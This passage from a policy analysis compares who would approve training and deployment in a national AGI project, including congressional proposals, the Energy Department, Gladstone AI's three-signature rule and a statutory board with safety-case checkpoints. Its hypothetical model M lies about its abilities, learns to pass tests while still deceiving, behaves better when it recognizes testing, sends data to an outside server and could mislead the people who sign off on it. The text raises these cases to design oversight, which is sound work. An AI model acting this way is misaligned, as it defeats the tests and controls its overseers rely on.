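Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but offered no specific investment strategies. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told them that China was racing toward AGI and that countries which exploit rapid technological change first can shift the balance of power. His argument was for speed, and requiring approvals would slow a project down. The political mood also favored speed. When Axios (2025) interviewed two other commissioners about the recommendation in February 2025, neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI much.

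The commission has not publicly named a decision-maker since. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2025) highlights ten recommendations as the most important. Nine are public and cover subjects such as drug supplies, the power grid, quantum computing and scam centers, but none sets up or mentions an AGI project. The other concerns "advanced technology competition" with China, and its text is in a classified annex. It might deal with AGI, in which case members of Congress with clearance may know who the commission thinks should be in charge.

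USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, has a chapter on China's effort to control every layer of AI technology, from silicon wafers to model weights. According to the summary in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commission now wants exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China won't use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. It also wants Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, to pass an independent security assessment and get time-limited authorization before Americans use them for certain purposes, including critical infrastructure and national security.

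That second idea is a checkpoint on deployment. The commission evidently accepts that some models shouldn't go into sensitive use until somebody has tested and approved them. It has proposed this rule for models a rival country has already released, but its 2024 plan for an American AGI has no equivalent.

### Who decides when a proposal names no one

If Congress adopted the commission's recommendation as written, decisions would follow the ordinary path for government contracts. Congress would give the executive branch money and contracting authority. The president would choose a department, probably Defense or Energy, unless Congress chose one in the budget. The department's secretary would set up a program office, which would sign a contract with a company. By default, authority would run from the president through the secretary to the people who manage the contract, and it would be limited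 to what the contract covers.

The last link is the contracting officer, an official with written authority to commit the government. Normally only this officer can change what a contractor has to do, so a secretary who wanted M's training delayed would tell the program office, and a contracting officer would send the company a letter. Federal research contracts often include a clause that lets the contracting officer stop the work for 90 days, almost exactly the delay in Aschenbrenner's example. Within that time the officer has to cancel the stop-work order or terminate the work. If the officer does neither, the company must resume work when the 90 days end.

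The stop-work clause was written for ordinary procurement and would work badly as pause authority over a frontier training run. A paused run would restart when a deadline passed, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse's design requires a board to decide before a disputed run restarts. The clause is also optional, and the Pentagon buys a lot of new technology through more flexible agreements that include it only if someone negotiates for it.

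The president could intervene at any point and decide personally. In practice, the president would hear about very few of the seven decisions, because a subordinate would first have to recognize that a request, such as one for internet access, was worth the president's time.

The National Security Council has no legal power to command, though many people would expect it to take charge of something this important. Congress created the council in the National Security Act of 1947 to advise the president on how domestic, foreign and military policy fit together. The Act also lets the president use it to coordinate the departments. The president chairs it, and its other members by law include the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury. Anything the members agree on takes effect when the president orders it or a secretary uses existing powers to carry it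 out.

The council would still be the natural place to discuss the three-month delay, because its members can consider the test results and the intelligence reports together. If they recommended waiting, the company could lawfully start the run anyway unless the president or the secretary had issued the company an order to wait in a form that the contract made binding.

The national security adviser, who runs the council's staff, is an awkward person to put in charge because the job doesn't require Senate confirmation. The general law on delegating presidential powers covers the heads of departments and agencies and officials whom the Senate has confirmed, so a president who wanted to delegate statutory powers permanently would normally choose one of them. Aschenbrenner's footnote about confirmation therefore matters more in practice than he claims. If the key officials had to be confirmed,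 the president could legally delegate the project's decisions to them, and senators could ask them under oath how they would use that authority.

An advisory staff can end up running operations anyway. In the mid-1980s members of the council's staff secretly arranged arms sales to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. The Tower Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, concluded in 1987 that the staff should not carry out operations. The staff would face the same temptation in an AGI project with no named decision-maker, because they would be close to the president and would know more about the whole project than almost anybody else.

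### Whom the silence favors

Critics can fairly say that a proposal that names no decision-maker in effect gives control to the president, who can act at once. Congress has to pass a law, which the president can veto, and a court can't act until someone sues. Both would also struggle to find out about a classified training run in time. The commission's plan would make this imbalance worse because it involves multiyear contracts. If Congress wanted to stop the project partway through, the government would usually have to pay the contractors for cancelling.

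This is right about Congress, but the president wouldn't gain everything Congress lost. Some of it would go to the company's managers, because a hastily drafted contract would probably cover post-training and internal deployment the least. This should trouble Aschenbrenner, who wants a government project partly so that no chief executive commands superintelligence alone. A vague contract would leave a chief executive in charge of several of the decisions that determine what it can do.

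Both proposals can be defended on the grounds that they argued for a project and never claimed to be writing its charter. Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction and says the details are "a story for another day." The commission was advising Congress, whose committees would write the law. People don't usually expect the first call for a new agency to include its voting rules. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, for example, didn't propose a Military Policy Committee.

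That reply is only partly convincing in the commission's case. In 2025 the commission recommended combining several export-control and sanctions offices into one body. It let Congress decide exactly where to put the new body, but said the head should report directly to the president or to a single cabinet official, free of the usual interagency process, because dividing responsibility among several agencies dilutes accountability. That took a few lines in a recommendation of the same general kind, and the commission could have included similar lines in its 2024 recommendation on AGI.

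Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project could come true without a charter, because the government could start the project whether or not anyone had planned it well. The missing details matter more to his claim that the project is the only sane option, because he prefers the government largely for having a better chain of command than a company. No such chain exists yet for most of the decisions before deployment, and he would be relying on the government to invent one while the project was already running.

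## A cabinet secretary decides: the Energy Department in the Genesis Mission and a Senate bill

The US Energy Department inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, which makes it an obvious home for a national AGI project. Two official texts would give its secretary a large role in AI, but neither includes the right to approve a frontier training run. One is the November 2025 order that launched the Genesis Mission, a science program. The other is a September 2025 Senate bill that would make AI companies take part in a testing program at the department.

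### What the secretary runs in the Genesis Mission

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) sets up a program to apply AI to scientific problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, gives the goal as doubling scientific productivity within a decade. This purpose is much narrower than that of the AGI project the congressional commission had recommended a year earlier. The two are easy to confuse because the order compares the program's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence.

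The Mission's work is ordinary science on a large scale. In its first year it assembled 297 research projects at 369 institutions, including one that aims to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours. The Energy Department's recent publications can mislead on this point. Its anniversary fact sheet, from November 2026, credits the Mission with its first "SI supercomputer," the administration's new term for an AI supercomputer.

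The order makes the energy secretary responsible for carrying out the Mission within the department. The secretary sets priorities and runs the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to combine supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. The secretary may pick a senior political appointee to manage daily operations. According to NETL, one of the department's laboratories, Secretary Chris Wright chose Darío Gil, the under secretary for science.

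The president's science adviser provides "general leadership" by coordinating the other participating agencies and issuing guidance to keep the Mission in line with national objectives. The order doesn't specify what happens if that guidance conflicts with the secretary's priorities. But it preserves the legal authority of department heads, so the secretary would probably prevail on matters that Congress has assigned to the Energy Department, unless the president intervened.

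The order assigns nobody to approve frontier training or deployment. The closest provision requires the secretary to set up procedures to vet and authorize users of the Mission's resources. Those procedures control who can use the supercomputer, but a vetted user could still train a dangerous model on it.

The department's platform has to be capable of large-scale model training. If a laboratory wanted to train the hypothetical model M on it, the secretary, who operates the platform, could refuse. But the order doesn't require the laboratory to ask. If the laboratory's director regarded M as just another scientific model, training could begin without the secretary knowing.

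The order is more careful about choosing research topics. It gave the secretary 60 days to propose at least 20 national challenges, and then gave the science adviser 30 days to review the list and coordinate an expanded one. It has no similar procedure for large training runs, though one could have been written in a paragraph. That omission is reasonable in a program for grid simulations and reactor design, but anyone who turned the Mission into an AGI project would have to write the approval rules from scratch.

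### What the Senate bill would let the secretary demand

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the second text on September 29, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create an evaluation program in the Energy Department and require the developers of the largest models to take part. They would have to give the secretary, on request, a model's code, training data, weights and details of its training. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy the model, and any violation would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

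Senator Hawley's office promised "real transparency" in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). That description is fair, because the bill is mostly about information. The program would offer classified testing, including attempts by skilled attackers to defeat a model's safeguards, and would send the developer a report on the risks. The bill sets no passing grade, so even if M did terribly in every test, a developer that had cooperated could read the report and release M the next day.

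A secretary might still be able to delay M. A company that hasn't answered a request for information is out of compliance and can't deploy, and the bill doesn't limit how many requests the secretary makes or how long testing takes. But the secretary may ask only for what the program needs, so a company could challenge a long series of demands in court. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), the bill gives the department no formal regulatory power, but its penalties make it "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation.

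The bill does not require permission to train. It does count anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of an advanced system as a developer, so the secretary could plausibly demand documents about M during training. But the bill defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so the company's lawyers could argue that M doesn't qualify until the run passes that number.

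The threshold is based on raw computation and does not adjust for better algorithms. The bill would not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if algorithms twice as efficient gave it the same effective compute as an older model trained with 1.8 × 10^26. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

The bill also does not cover internal deployment, because it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. M could spend a year writing its successor's code without counting as deployed. The secretary could learn a lot about this use by asking the company, and could fine it for refusing to answer, but could not order it to stop.

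The bill mentions nationalization once. If superintelligence seems likely to arise, the program would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures." The secretary would study nationalization and could recommend it, but the bill gives no one the power to take over a company. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing, and then update it every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

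The bill might not apply to a national AGI project. It imposes duties on a "person" who develops an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and courts usually presume that "person" in a federal statute excludes the government. If the Energy Department trained M for the government's own use, the department could well be exempt from its own evaluation program. A company that trained M under contract would have a weaker claim to exemption, though it might argue that a model built only for the government was not for use in commerce.

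### The bill's status, and a different bill that Ted Cruz blocked

The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee in September 2025. A year later, its sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, September 15, 2026). They argued that recent attacks by rogue AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. The program could also advance as part of a broader AI bill. Senator Blackburn's office has posted a draft of one, with a section on an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" and another on the obligation to participate in it.

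On September 29, 2026, exactly a year after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a separate AI safety bill by unanimous consent. Any one senator can block such a request, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, did. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. The board would have set enforceable technical standards, and frontier developers would have had to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release.

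Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges." He was working on his own bill about catastrophic risks. His objection is a bad sign for the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which is before his committee and would also put a cabinet department in charge, though with less power over releases than Warner's board would have had.

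### Official approvers in other countries

No other government appears to have published a plan for a national AGI project that names a minister or agency as the approver of training runs. South Korea has something like a national project, though its stated aim is to build competitive Korean models. In 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to receive public support, including computing power, and it drops teams after periodic evaluations. Dropped teams lose this support but may keep training at their own expense. China has an official approver, but only for release. Under rules from 2023, companies must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules don't cover training or internal deployment because they exempt models that a developer hasn't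 offered to the public.

### The case for putting a secretary in charge

Congress could go much further than either text and give the energy secretary the right to approve each of the seven decisions about M. The main advantage is that everyone would know who was responsible, and the secretary could not plausibly blame a committee if a run went wrong. The Senate confirms the secretary, and congressional committees can summon the secretary to testify.

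The Energy Department also has resources that most departments lack, including 17 national laboratories, some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and thousands of people with clearances to work on nuclear weapons. Its nuclear security agency began testing Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in 2024. The department has an intelligence office too, which would help with Aschenbrenner's example of the three-month delay. The secretary could hear from the scientists who ran the worrying tests and the analysts who knew about the Chinese theft before deciding.

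The Energy Department is weaker on experience with frontier models. Most of the people who know how to train one work at the companies, and a laboratory that excels at simulating warheads may be slow to notice that a language model is behaving strangely. A secretary would need to hire people with that experience or rely on the company's account of its own tests.

The president can dismiss a secretary at will, so a refusal to approve M would last only as long as the president tolerated it. A president who wanted to go ahead would have to overrule or replace the secretary, which might cause delay and would probably attract attention, but the secretary could not ultimately stop the president.

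### Promoting the program and judging its safety

A harder problem is that the secretary would be responsible both for making the project succeed and for deciding whether it was safe. The Energy Department already promotes AI enthusiastically. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Gil had spent months making the case to Congress for more money. The department says its partners have contributed $2.5 billion in tools and computing. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a partnership with Microsoft, which trains its own large models. If the Senate bill passed, the department might have to test the AI systems of companies supplying its flagship program, and perhaps fine those companies.

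This is normal for a department with a program to run. It becomes a problem when bad test results for M arrive the week before the secretary has to ask Congress for another year's budget. Without lying, the secretary could let training continue while asking for one more round of analysis before calling the results serious.

Congress has dealt with this conflict before. A 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging private nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. In 1961 the commission separated its regulatory staff from the staff who developed reactors, but the same commissioners still oversaw both. Small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970 suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core. At the commission's long hearings on the problem in 1972 and 1973, some scientists from its own laboratories testified that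 they doubted its safety rules. By then critics had little trust in the commission to judge reactors it was also promoting.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the Atomic Energy Commission's work between the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing and safety, and a research agency, which took over reactor development and weapons production. In 1977 Congress merged the research agency into the new Energy Department. The energy secretary therefore heads the department that inherited the commission's job of promoting nuclear technology. Making the same official the judge of AI safety would again combine promotion with safety oversight, the arrangement Congress abandoned in 1974.

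The split is only moderate evidence against doing so. Congress also wanted a single agency for energy research after the 1973 oil embargo, so safety was not its only motive. The split also did not immediately change the culture. President Carter's commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident found that some of the old promotional attitude survived at the new regulator.

The weapons plants are better evidence, because Congress left them out of the split. The Energy Department continued to make weapons material and mostly continued to judge the safety of its own nuclear facilities. In 1987 and 1988 it shut down its weapons-material reactors over safety concerns. In 1989 FBI agents raided its Rocky Flats plant in Colorado to investigate environmental crimes, and the contractor that ran the plant later pleaded guilty. Secrecy and Cold War production targets were partly to blame,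 but an AGI project racing against China would also be secretive and have targets to meet.

Congress chose a milder remedy for the weapons plants than for civilian reactors. In 1988 it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which investigates and makes public recommendations. The secretary can reject them but has to explain why. A similar board for AI would make it harder to hide bad test results, though the secretary could still approve the training run.

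It would probably be better for the secretary to propose training runs and authorize the small ones, while a person or body outside the department approves the most dangerous steps. That person or body would need AI experts with security clearances, and many of the obvious candidates would already work for the secretary. In 1974 Congress had an existing regulatory staff it could move to the new commission. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create such a staff for AI. It would also require the secretary to advise Congress on whether permanent oversight needs a new agency, even though that agency might take over the program the secretary runs.

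## Several leaders must sign: Gladstone AI's superintelligence project

Another way to stop one official from both promoting a project and judging its safety is to require several signatures. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) recommends this for the most dangerous training runs. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI and security. They and Beall also wrote *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an action plan on advanced AI for the State Department to review, though the views in it were their own.

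### More than 100 interviews, most of them anonymous

The brothers spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces veterans, intelligence officers, AI researchers and executives, data center builders and constitutional lawyers. They also toured a large AI data center with former special forces operators, who quickly thought of cheap ways to disable it. Most of their recommendations are about preventing that kind of attack, and five of the report's 62 pages cover the chain of command.

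Readers know most of the interviewees only by descriptions such as "former Mossad cyber operative." Anonymity was probably necessary, because many researchers told the brothers that their companies don't let them talk to the government, but it makes the evidence hard to weigh. The brothers report, based on discussions with 12 people, that researchers typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at 10 to 80 percent. Some claims come from a single person, such as a former OpenAI researcher who told them that the function of the company's new board was "to pretend to oversee the company." Some current employees disagreed, and Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* includes OpenAI's statement that a committee of its board oversees its security program.

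The published version replaces sensitive passages with asterisks. According to the brothers, the full version circulated in the Trump White House. The redactions mostly hide security weaknesses and plans for slowing down China. The chapter on the chain of command has no redactions, so its gaps are also in the full version. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, the brothers said they had deliberately avoided the questions of which legal powers the government would use and how it would organize the project. They also took no position on whether the government should start one.

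### Three signatures for a dangerous run

The rule concerns training runs that the project expects to produce significant weapons capabilities, because the same runs could raise the risk of losing control of the AI. Harris and Harris would "probably want" leaders from different parts of the project, such as strategy, security and control, to sign off on such a run. The strategy leader would consider what rivals are doing and what the United States would gain, the security leader would worry about theft and sabotage, and the control leader would judge whether people could keep the new model doing what they intended.

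These concerns often conflict, as in Aschenbrenner's example of the three-month delay. A single director could settle such conflicts privately, without recording what the project was giving up. If three people have to sign, one of them can refuse, and the others then have to address the objector's reason.

The rule depends on a forecast, and Harris and Harris don't say who makes it. If the hypothetical model M is forecast to get better at software engineering but to gain no more dangerous abilities, the run might start without any of the three signatures. A fixed threshold of effective compute would be cruder, but it wouldn't depend on predicting M's abilities, and an impatient team would find it much harder to argue that the threshold didn't apply.

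Harris and Harris also want the project to be able to halt development if there is a serious security breach, technical evidence that a superintelligence would be too hard to control, or signs that oversight is failing. The security leader would presumably report a breach, and the control leader the technical evidence. Nobody signs on behalf of oversight, so it's unclear who would report that it was failing. It's also unclear who could order a halt in any of these cases.

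### The official for AI control

A former senior intelligence executive suggested to the brothers that the project have "a kind of ombudsman of AI control." An ombudsman usually investigates complaints and recommends remedies, but the brothers want this role to have more power than that. They want at least one full-time official with deep technical expertise and "some amount of authority" over development and deployment across the whole project. This official would report directly to the project's leadership.

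The official would assess the risks when models become more capable and when the project loosens their containment, the restrictions that keep a model from acting outside its assigned environment. The project might loosen these so that a model could help with cyberattacks, for example. For M, that would count as widening its permissions, a decision that neither the Genesis order nor the Hawley-Blumenthal bill addresses.

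Harris and Harris give a good reason for the direct line to leadership. Warning signs may be ambiguous, and people in a race will be tempted by superficial fixes. Suppose tests show that M lies about its abilities. Engineers could train it until it passes, but it might have learned only to lie in ways the tests don't detect. Someone has to understand the difference between passing the tests and no longer lying, and be able to tell a person who can stop the deployment.

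"Some amount of authority" could mean a veto or little more than a right to be heard. Perrigo interprets it to mean that leaders responsible for containment could block more powerful systems if they judged the risk too high. That reading fits the purpose of the job, but it goes further than what Harris and Harris promise.

It's also unclear whether this official would sign for control. If so, they might have to refuse a run their own boss had already signed off on. If not, whoever does sign could approve a run the official had advised against.

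Harris and Harris would also share authority among ordinary users of the models. Once tests show that a model is too persuasive, nobody should be able to query it alone. The project could test for this by having some staff use its models to try to convince colleagues of a false but strategically important claim. The signatories face the same danger, since a model could mislead all three at once if they each ask it to summarize the risks of training its successor.

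### The Energy Department supervises, and companies do the work

After talking to officials from dozens of departments and agencies, Harris and Harris concluded that if one department oversees the project, it will probably have to be the Energy Department, partly because of its experience with supercomputers and security. The CIA, the National Security Agency and other bodies would help. The department could pay a group of federally funded research centers, which outside organizations run for the government, to oversee the project.

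But most of the specialists Gladstone AI asked, including some in government, doubted that the government could run a frontier AI project day to day. The department would therefore supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control and the integrity of the chain of command. The AI companies would build the models in a public-private partnership.

The government would want the final say on strategy, security and control, so the companies might hold none of the three signing roles and still make every decision that nobody had classified as major.

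Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for the whole project, because the largest cloud companies were expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. Private investors would keep funding more capable models and share the profits from any that the project could sell securely. The government would pay for security, control and oversight. This protects the control team's budget from investors, which is sensible. But investors would still want the project to sell M as early as possible, and Harris and Harris don't say who would decide whether M was safe to sell.

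Gladstone AI also wants Congress to provide money that doesn't expire at the end of the fiscal year, so that a budget standoff couldn't freeze the project. It acknowledges in a footnote that Congress gives up some of its power by doing this. That is a significant drawback for a project meant to be answerable to elected representatives.

### Which decisions can't wait

Harris and Harris want safeguards "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" so that no person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. The nuclear chain of command is a strange model for this because the president alone can order a launch. Officers can question whether an order is legal, but the Congressional Research Service says this would be more likely to change the order than to lead them to refuse it. Nuclear forces also require two people to act together at many points, which stops a rogue subordinate but doesn't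 constrain the president.

The comparison is more useful on delegation. Harris and Harris point out that in some contexts "base commanders or similar personnel" have had authority to launch so they can respond quickly. The declassified evidence supports a narrower claim. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, shows that President Eisenhower gave a few top commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies, such as a nuclear attack on the United States when nobody could reach him. The permission lasted only until they could reach him or whoever was acting in his place. Eisenhower thought that delegating to a "local commander" would go too far, and a record published by the National Security Archive shows that he worried commanders might pass the authority down without his approval.

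An AGI project could copy Eisenhower's limits by naming the people who may act, listing the emergencies in which they may do so, and ending their authority as soon as a superior is available. If M starts sending unexplained data to an outside server at 3 a.m., the officer on duty could disconnect M, but someone else would have to decide whether to reconnect it.

Harris and Harris would let cyber operators and national security leaders make some urgent decisions within narrow limits, and would send others to an official with "greater democratic accountability." They leave it to the project's designers to determine which decisions go to whom. Very few training decisions should count as urgent, since a run that takes months can nearly always start a day later. Hastings-Woodhouse sorts decisions by reversibility, suggesting that a board approve those the project might be unable to reverse by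 a larger majority.

Authorizing a model also differs fundamentally from authorizing a weapon. A nuclear weapon's operators can choose little more than where to aim and whether to fire, whereas someone with access to M can type almost anything. If three leaders approve using M to defend the power grid, they haven't approved every instruction an operator might give it. Harris and Harris ask how the project could check the prompts for its most dangerous models, and what codes or keys it should require.

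They leave several other questions open:

- how many people must independently approve a major decision
- which decisions count as major
- who checks the chain of command for duress, foreign influence and insecure communications
- how to remove a compromised leader without creating a removal process that someone could also compromise

The rules for removing leaders could undermine any signature requirement. If the strategy and security leaders could vote to remove the control leader, a rule requiring all three signatures would in practice require only two. If the project's director could remove any of them, one signature might be enough.

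### A disputed scale-up under three voting rules

Suppose M's team asks for an eightfold increase in effective compute. The strategy leader supports the request because intelligence reports suggest that a Chinese competitor is only four months behind. The control leader opposes it because M has begun to behave better whenever it recognizes that it is being tested. The security leader is satisfied with the data center and has no strong opinion about M's behavior. Harris and Harris don't choose a voting rule, so their proposal doesn't settle whether the request would be approved.

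If all three must agree, the run doesn't start unless they settle their disagreement, which could take weeks. The strategy leader could offer a compromise, such as doubling the compute instead and testing M again before going further, which might be better than either side's original position. But a control leader who was too cautious, or working for a foreign government, would have the same veto. Waiting also uses up the four-month lead. Harris and Harris value a lead partly because it gives researchers time to solve the control problem, but they accept that pushing ahead without a solution "could create more problems than it solves."

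If two of the three signatures are enough, the security leader decides whenever the other two leaders disagree. This is quick, and there can't be a tie unless someone abstains. But it gives the deciding vote on a control problem to someone whose job is to stop spies and saboteurs.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much requiring all three leaders to agree matters. Suppose the larger model would be uncontrollable. The control leader has an 80 percent chance of noticing, each of the other two independently has a 10 percent chance, and anyone who notices refuses to sign. If all three must agree, the dangerous run starts only when they all miss the problem, which happens 16 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9). If two signatures are enough, it starts 85 percent of the time, usually because the other two outvote the control leader.

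Unanimity also blocks more safe runs. If each leader has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing a safe run, unanimity blocks it 27 percent of the time, compared with only about 3 percent under the two-of-three rule. Someone mostly afraid of losing to China might therefore accept the extra danger of the two-of-three rule. But majority voting works best when the voters are about equally good at judging the same question, and Harris and Harris want each leader to judge a different question.

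The project could instead require all three signatures but allow an appeal to the president. The strategy leader would appeal, and the president would hear both sides and might decide within a week. This would prevent a permanent deadlock, but it would reduce the control leader's veto to a power to delay the run and force a hearing. A president might still hesitate to overrule a written warning. Safety would then depend on how well the president understood M's test results. If the control leader could speak to the president only through the project's leadership, the warning might be much milder by the time the president heard it.

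The appeal rule would also have to specify whether training pauses during an appeal. If it continued, the president would be deciding whether to throw away a week of very expensive work. If the strategy leader already knew that the president wanted the run, they would have little reason to compromise with the control leader.

The best of these rules for leaders with separate areas of expertise seems to be unanimity, with a fast appeal to the president and no training until the president decides. It would still give one person the last word, which Harris and Harris hoped to avoid, and it would work only if the three leaders were willing to disagree with one another.

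### Signatories who share a boss

Three signatures add little protection if the same person chose all three leaders and can dismiss them. The project's director might tell each of them privately that the scale-up has to happen. If the director's opinion settles half of all cases in the calculation above, and the director has only a 10 percent chance of noticing that the model is uncontrollable, the dangerous run would start 53 percent of the time instead of 16 percent, even with a unanimity rule.

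Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, which is about how a small group could use AI to seize power, recommends sharing AI capabilities with several independent stakeholders. It also recommends safeguards that would hold against senior executives, and technical experts in both the legislature and the executive branch. Harris and Harris want the project to answer to elected representatives, but they don't include Congress among the required signers.

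One of their partial answers is to have the oversight team talk to the project's researchers "directly and constantly" instead of relying on its leaders for information. Dozens of people in companies and government had complained to the brothers that AI companies use their policy teams to filter what officials hear. With direct access, a control leader could ask the people who tested M what they had seen and would be much harder to mislead, but might still be afraid of losing the job.

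Harris and Harris also want strong whistleblower protections and a duty to report problems. The duty might help more than the protections, because a researcher who reports a problem can truthfully say that the rules required it. Their most detailed protection covers researchers who contradict company managers in assessments they give to project leadership. That would help if the managers were hiding bad results from the director, but not if the director wanted to ignore those results. They also want whistleblowers to be able to reach national security officials without going through company executives, which could let them bypass the director too.

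Gladstone AI's other answer is to put the checks in place well before the project needs them, because they think excessive concentration of power in such a project would be impossible to fix afterward. This is probably their best argument. Before M exists, nobody knows which leader will want to stop it, so it should be easier to agree on fair rules. But the rules would have to be hard to change. Otherwise the director could wait until the control leader objected and then replace that leader.

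Different officials could appoint the signatories. For example, the energy secretary could choose the control leader, and the director of national intelligence could choose the security leader. Harris and Harris worry that a political appointee who happened to oversee the project could end up with more power than any leader in history. Separate appointments would make that less likely, but they would do much less to restrain a president, who could dismiss both appointing officials.

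## A statutory board votes: Hastings-Woodhouse's centralized project

Congress could create a board by statute and give it the power to approve the most dangerous steps, which would make it harder for a director or president to pressure the people who sign off on a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes such a board, though she takes no position on whether the government should take over AGI development. She draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and specifies who makes decisions about a model in much more detail than Aschenbrenner, the congressional commission or Harris and Harris do.

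### Who would sit on the board

Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilians to lead the board because AGI would have many uses outside the military. The members would be technical experts who could scrutinize a team's safety claims, and they would have full votes. She wants to avoid repeating the arrangement of 1945, when the four physicists who advised the Interim Committee had no vote.

Hastings-Woodhouse models the appointment of board members on two nuclear safety bodies. The president nominates up to five members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three can belong to the same party. The law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose. The energy secretary can reject the board's recommendations. The president and Senate appoint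 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners in much the same way, but the law doesn't require a particular level of expertise.

The expertise requirement for AI would be hard to write because researchers disagree about who the experts on its dangers are. Hastings-Woodhouse cites informal polling at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, where many researchers didn't know the term "artificial general intelligence." In a survey of 111 AI experts, most hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She would therefore choose members for their understanding of how AI could escape control or cause mass harm, and would be wary of treating a long list of machine learning papers as proof of that understanding. She suggests looking for candidates at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research,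 and among people who test defense technology.

A senator could object that this method favors people who are worried about AI. In the survey of 111 experts, familiarity with the concepts strongly predicted how much risk people saw. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. The limit on party membership wouldn't resolve this objection, because concern about AI doesn't follow party lines. Hawley and Blumenthal, who wrote their bill together, are from different parties. Reserving a seat or two for engineers who have run frontier training would help more, but the project may already have hired most of them.

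### Four checkpoints, each with a vote

An act of Congress would give the board two main powers. The board could approve or refuse the training of a large model at a new compute threshold, and it could do the same for particular research uses of a model inside the project. The small training jobs that engineers run to tune settings or find bugs would mostly not need the board's approval. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify how large an increase in compute counts as a new threshold.

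These powers go well beyond those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a closer comparison because it makes binding rules, but it delegates much of its authority to nearly 3,000 employees who oversee 54 power plants. The AGI board would decide the important cases itself.

The hypothetical model M would have to pass four checkpoints:

1. Before pre-training, when the evidence has to come from earlier models and from forecasts.
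2. Between pre-training and post-training.
3. Before internal deployment, which the board can approve for some purposes and not others.
4. Before each expansion of M's access to systems, data or computing power.

At each one, the technical team would present a safety case to the board, and M could proceed only if a supermajority voted for it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a step is acceptably safe. The burden of proof is on the team, so a lack of known problems with M isn't enough. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the rule that reactor designers must show they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The board would set similar limits for AI, and it might tolerate less risk of losing control of a model than of concentrating power in too few hands. Each safety case would also need an emergency plan for dangers that appear after staff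 start using M.

Two other teams would check this work. A risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of each kind of disaster at every checkpoint, and an audit team would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods. Both teams would be part of the project, although Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a special inspector general, like the one who monitored the reconstruction of Afghanistan, could do the auditing instead. That would be worthwhile, because otherwise the board would get nearly all its evidence from people who work for the project it is judging.

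Small risks at single checkpoints also add up. Suppose the board accepts a 1 percent chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, M passes four checkpoints, and four successors then do the same. If the risks are independent, the total chance of catastrophe across those 20 approvals is about 18 percent, even though every vote was within the limit. The risk monitoring team would forecast several steps ahead, which should make the problem visible. The board would still need a limit for the project as a whole, and Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't propose one.

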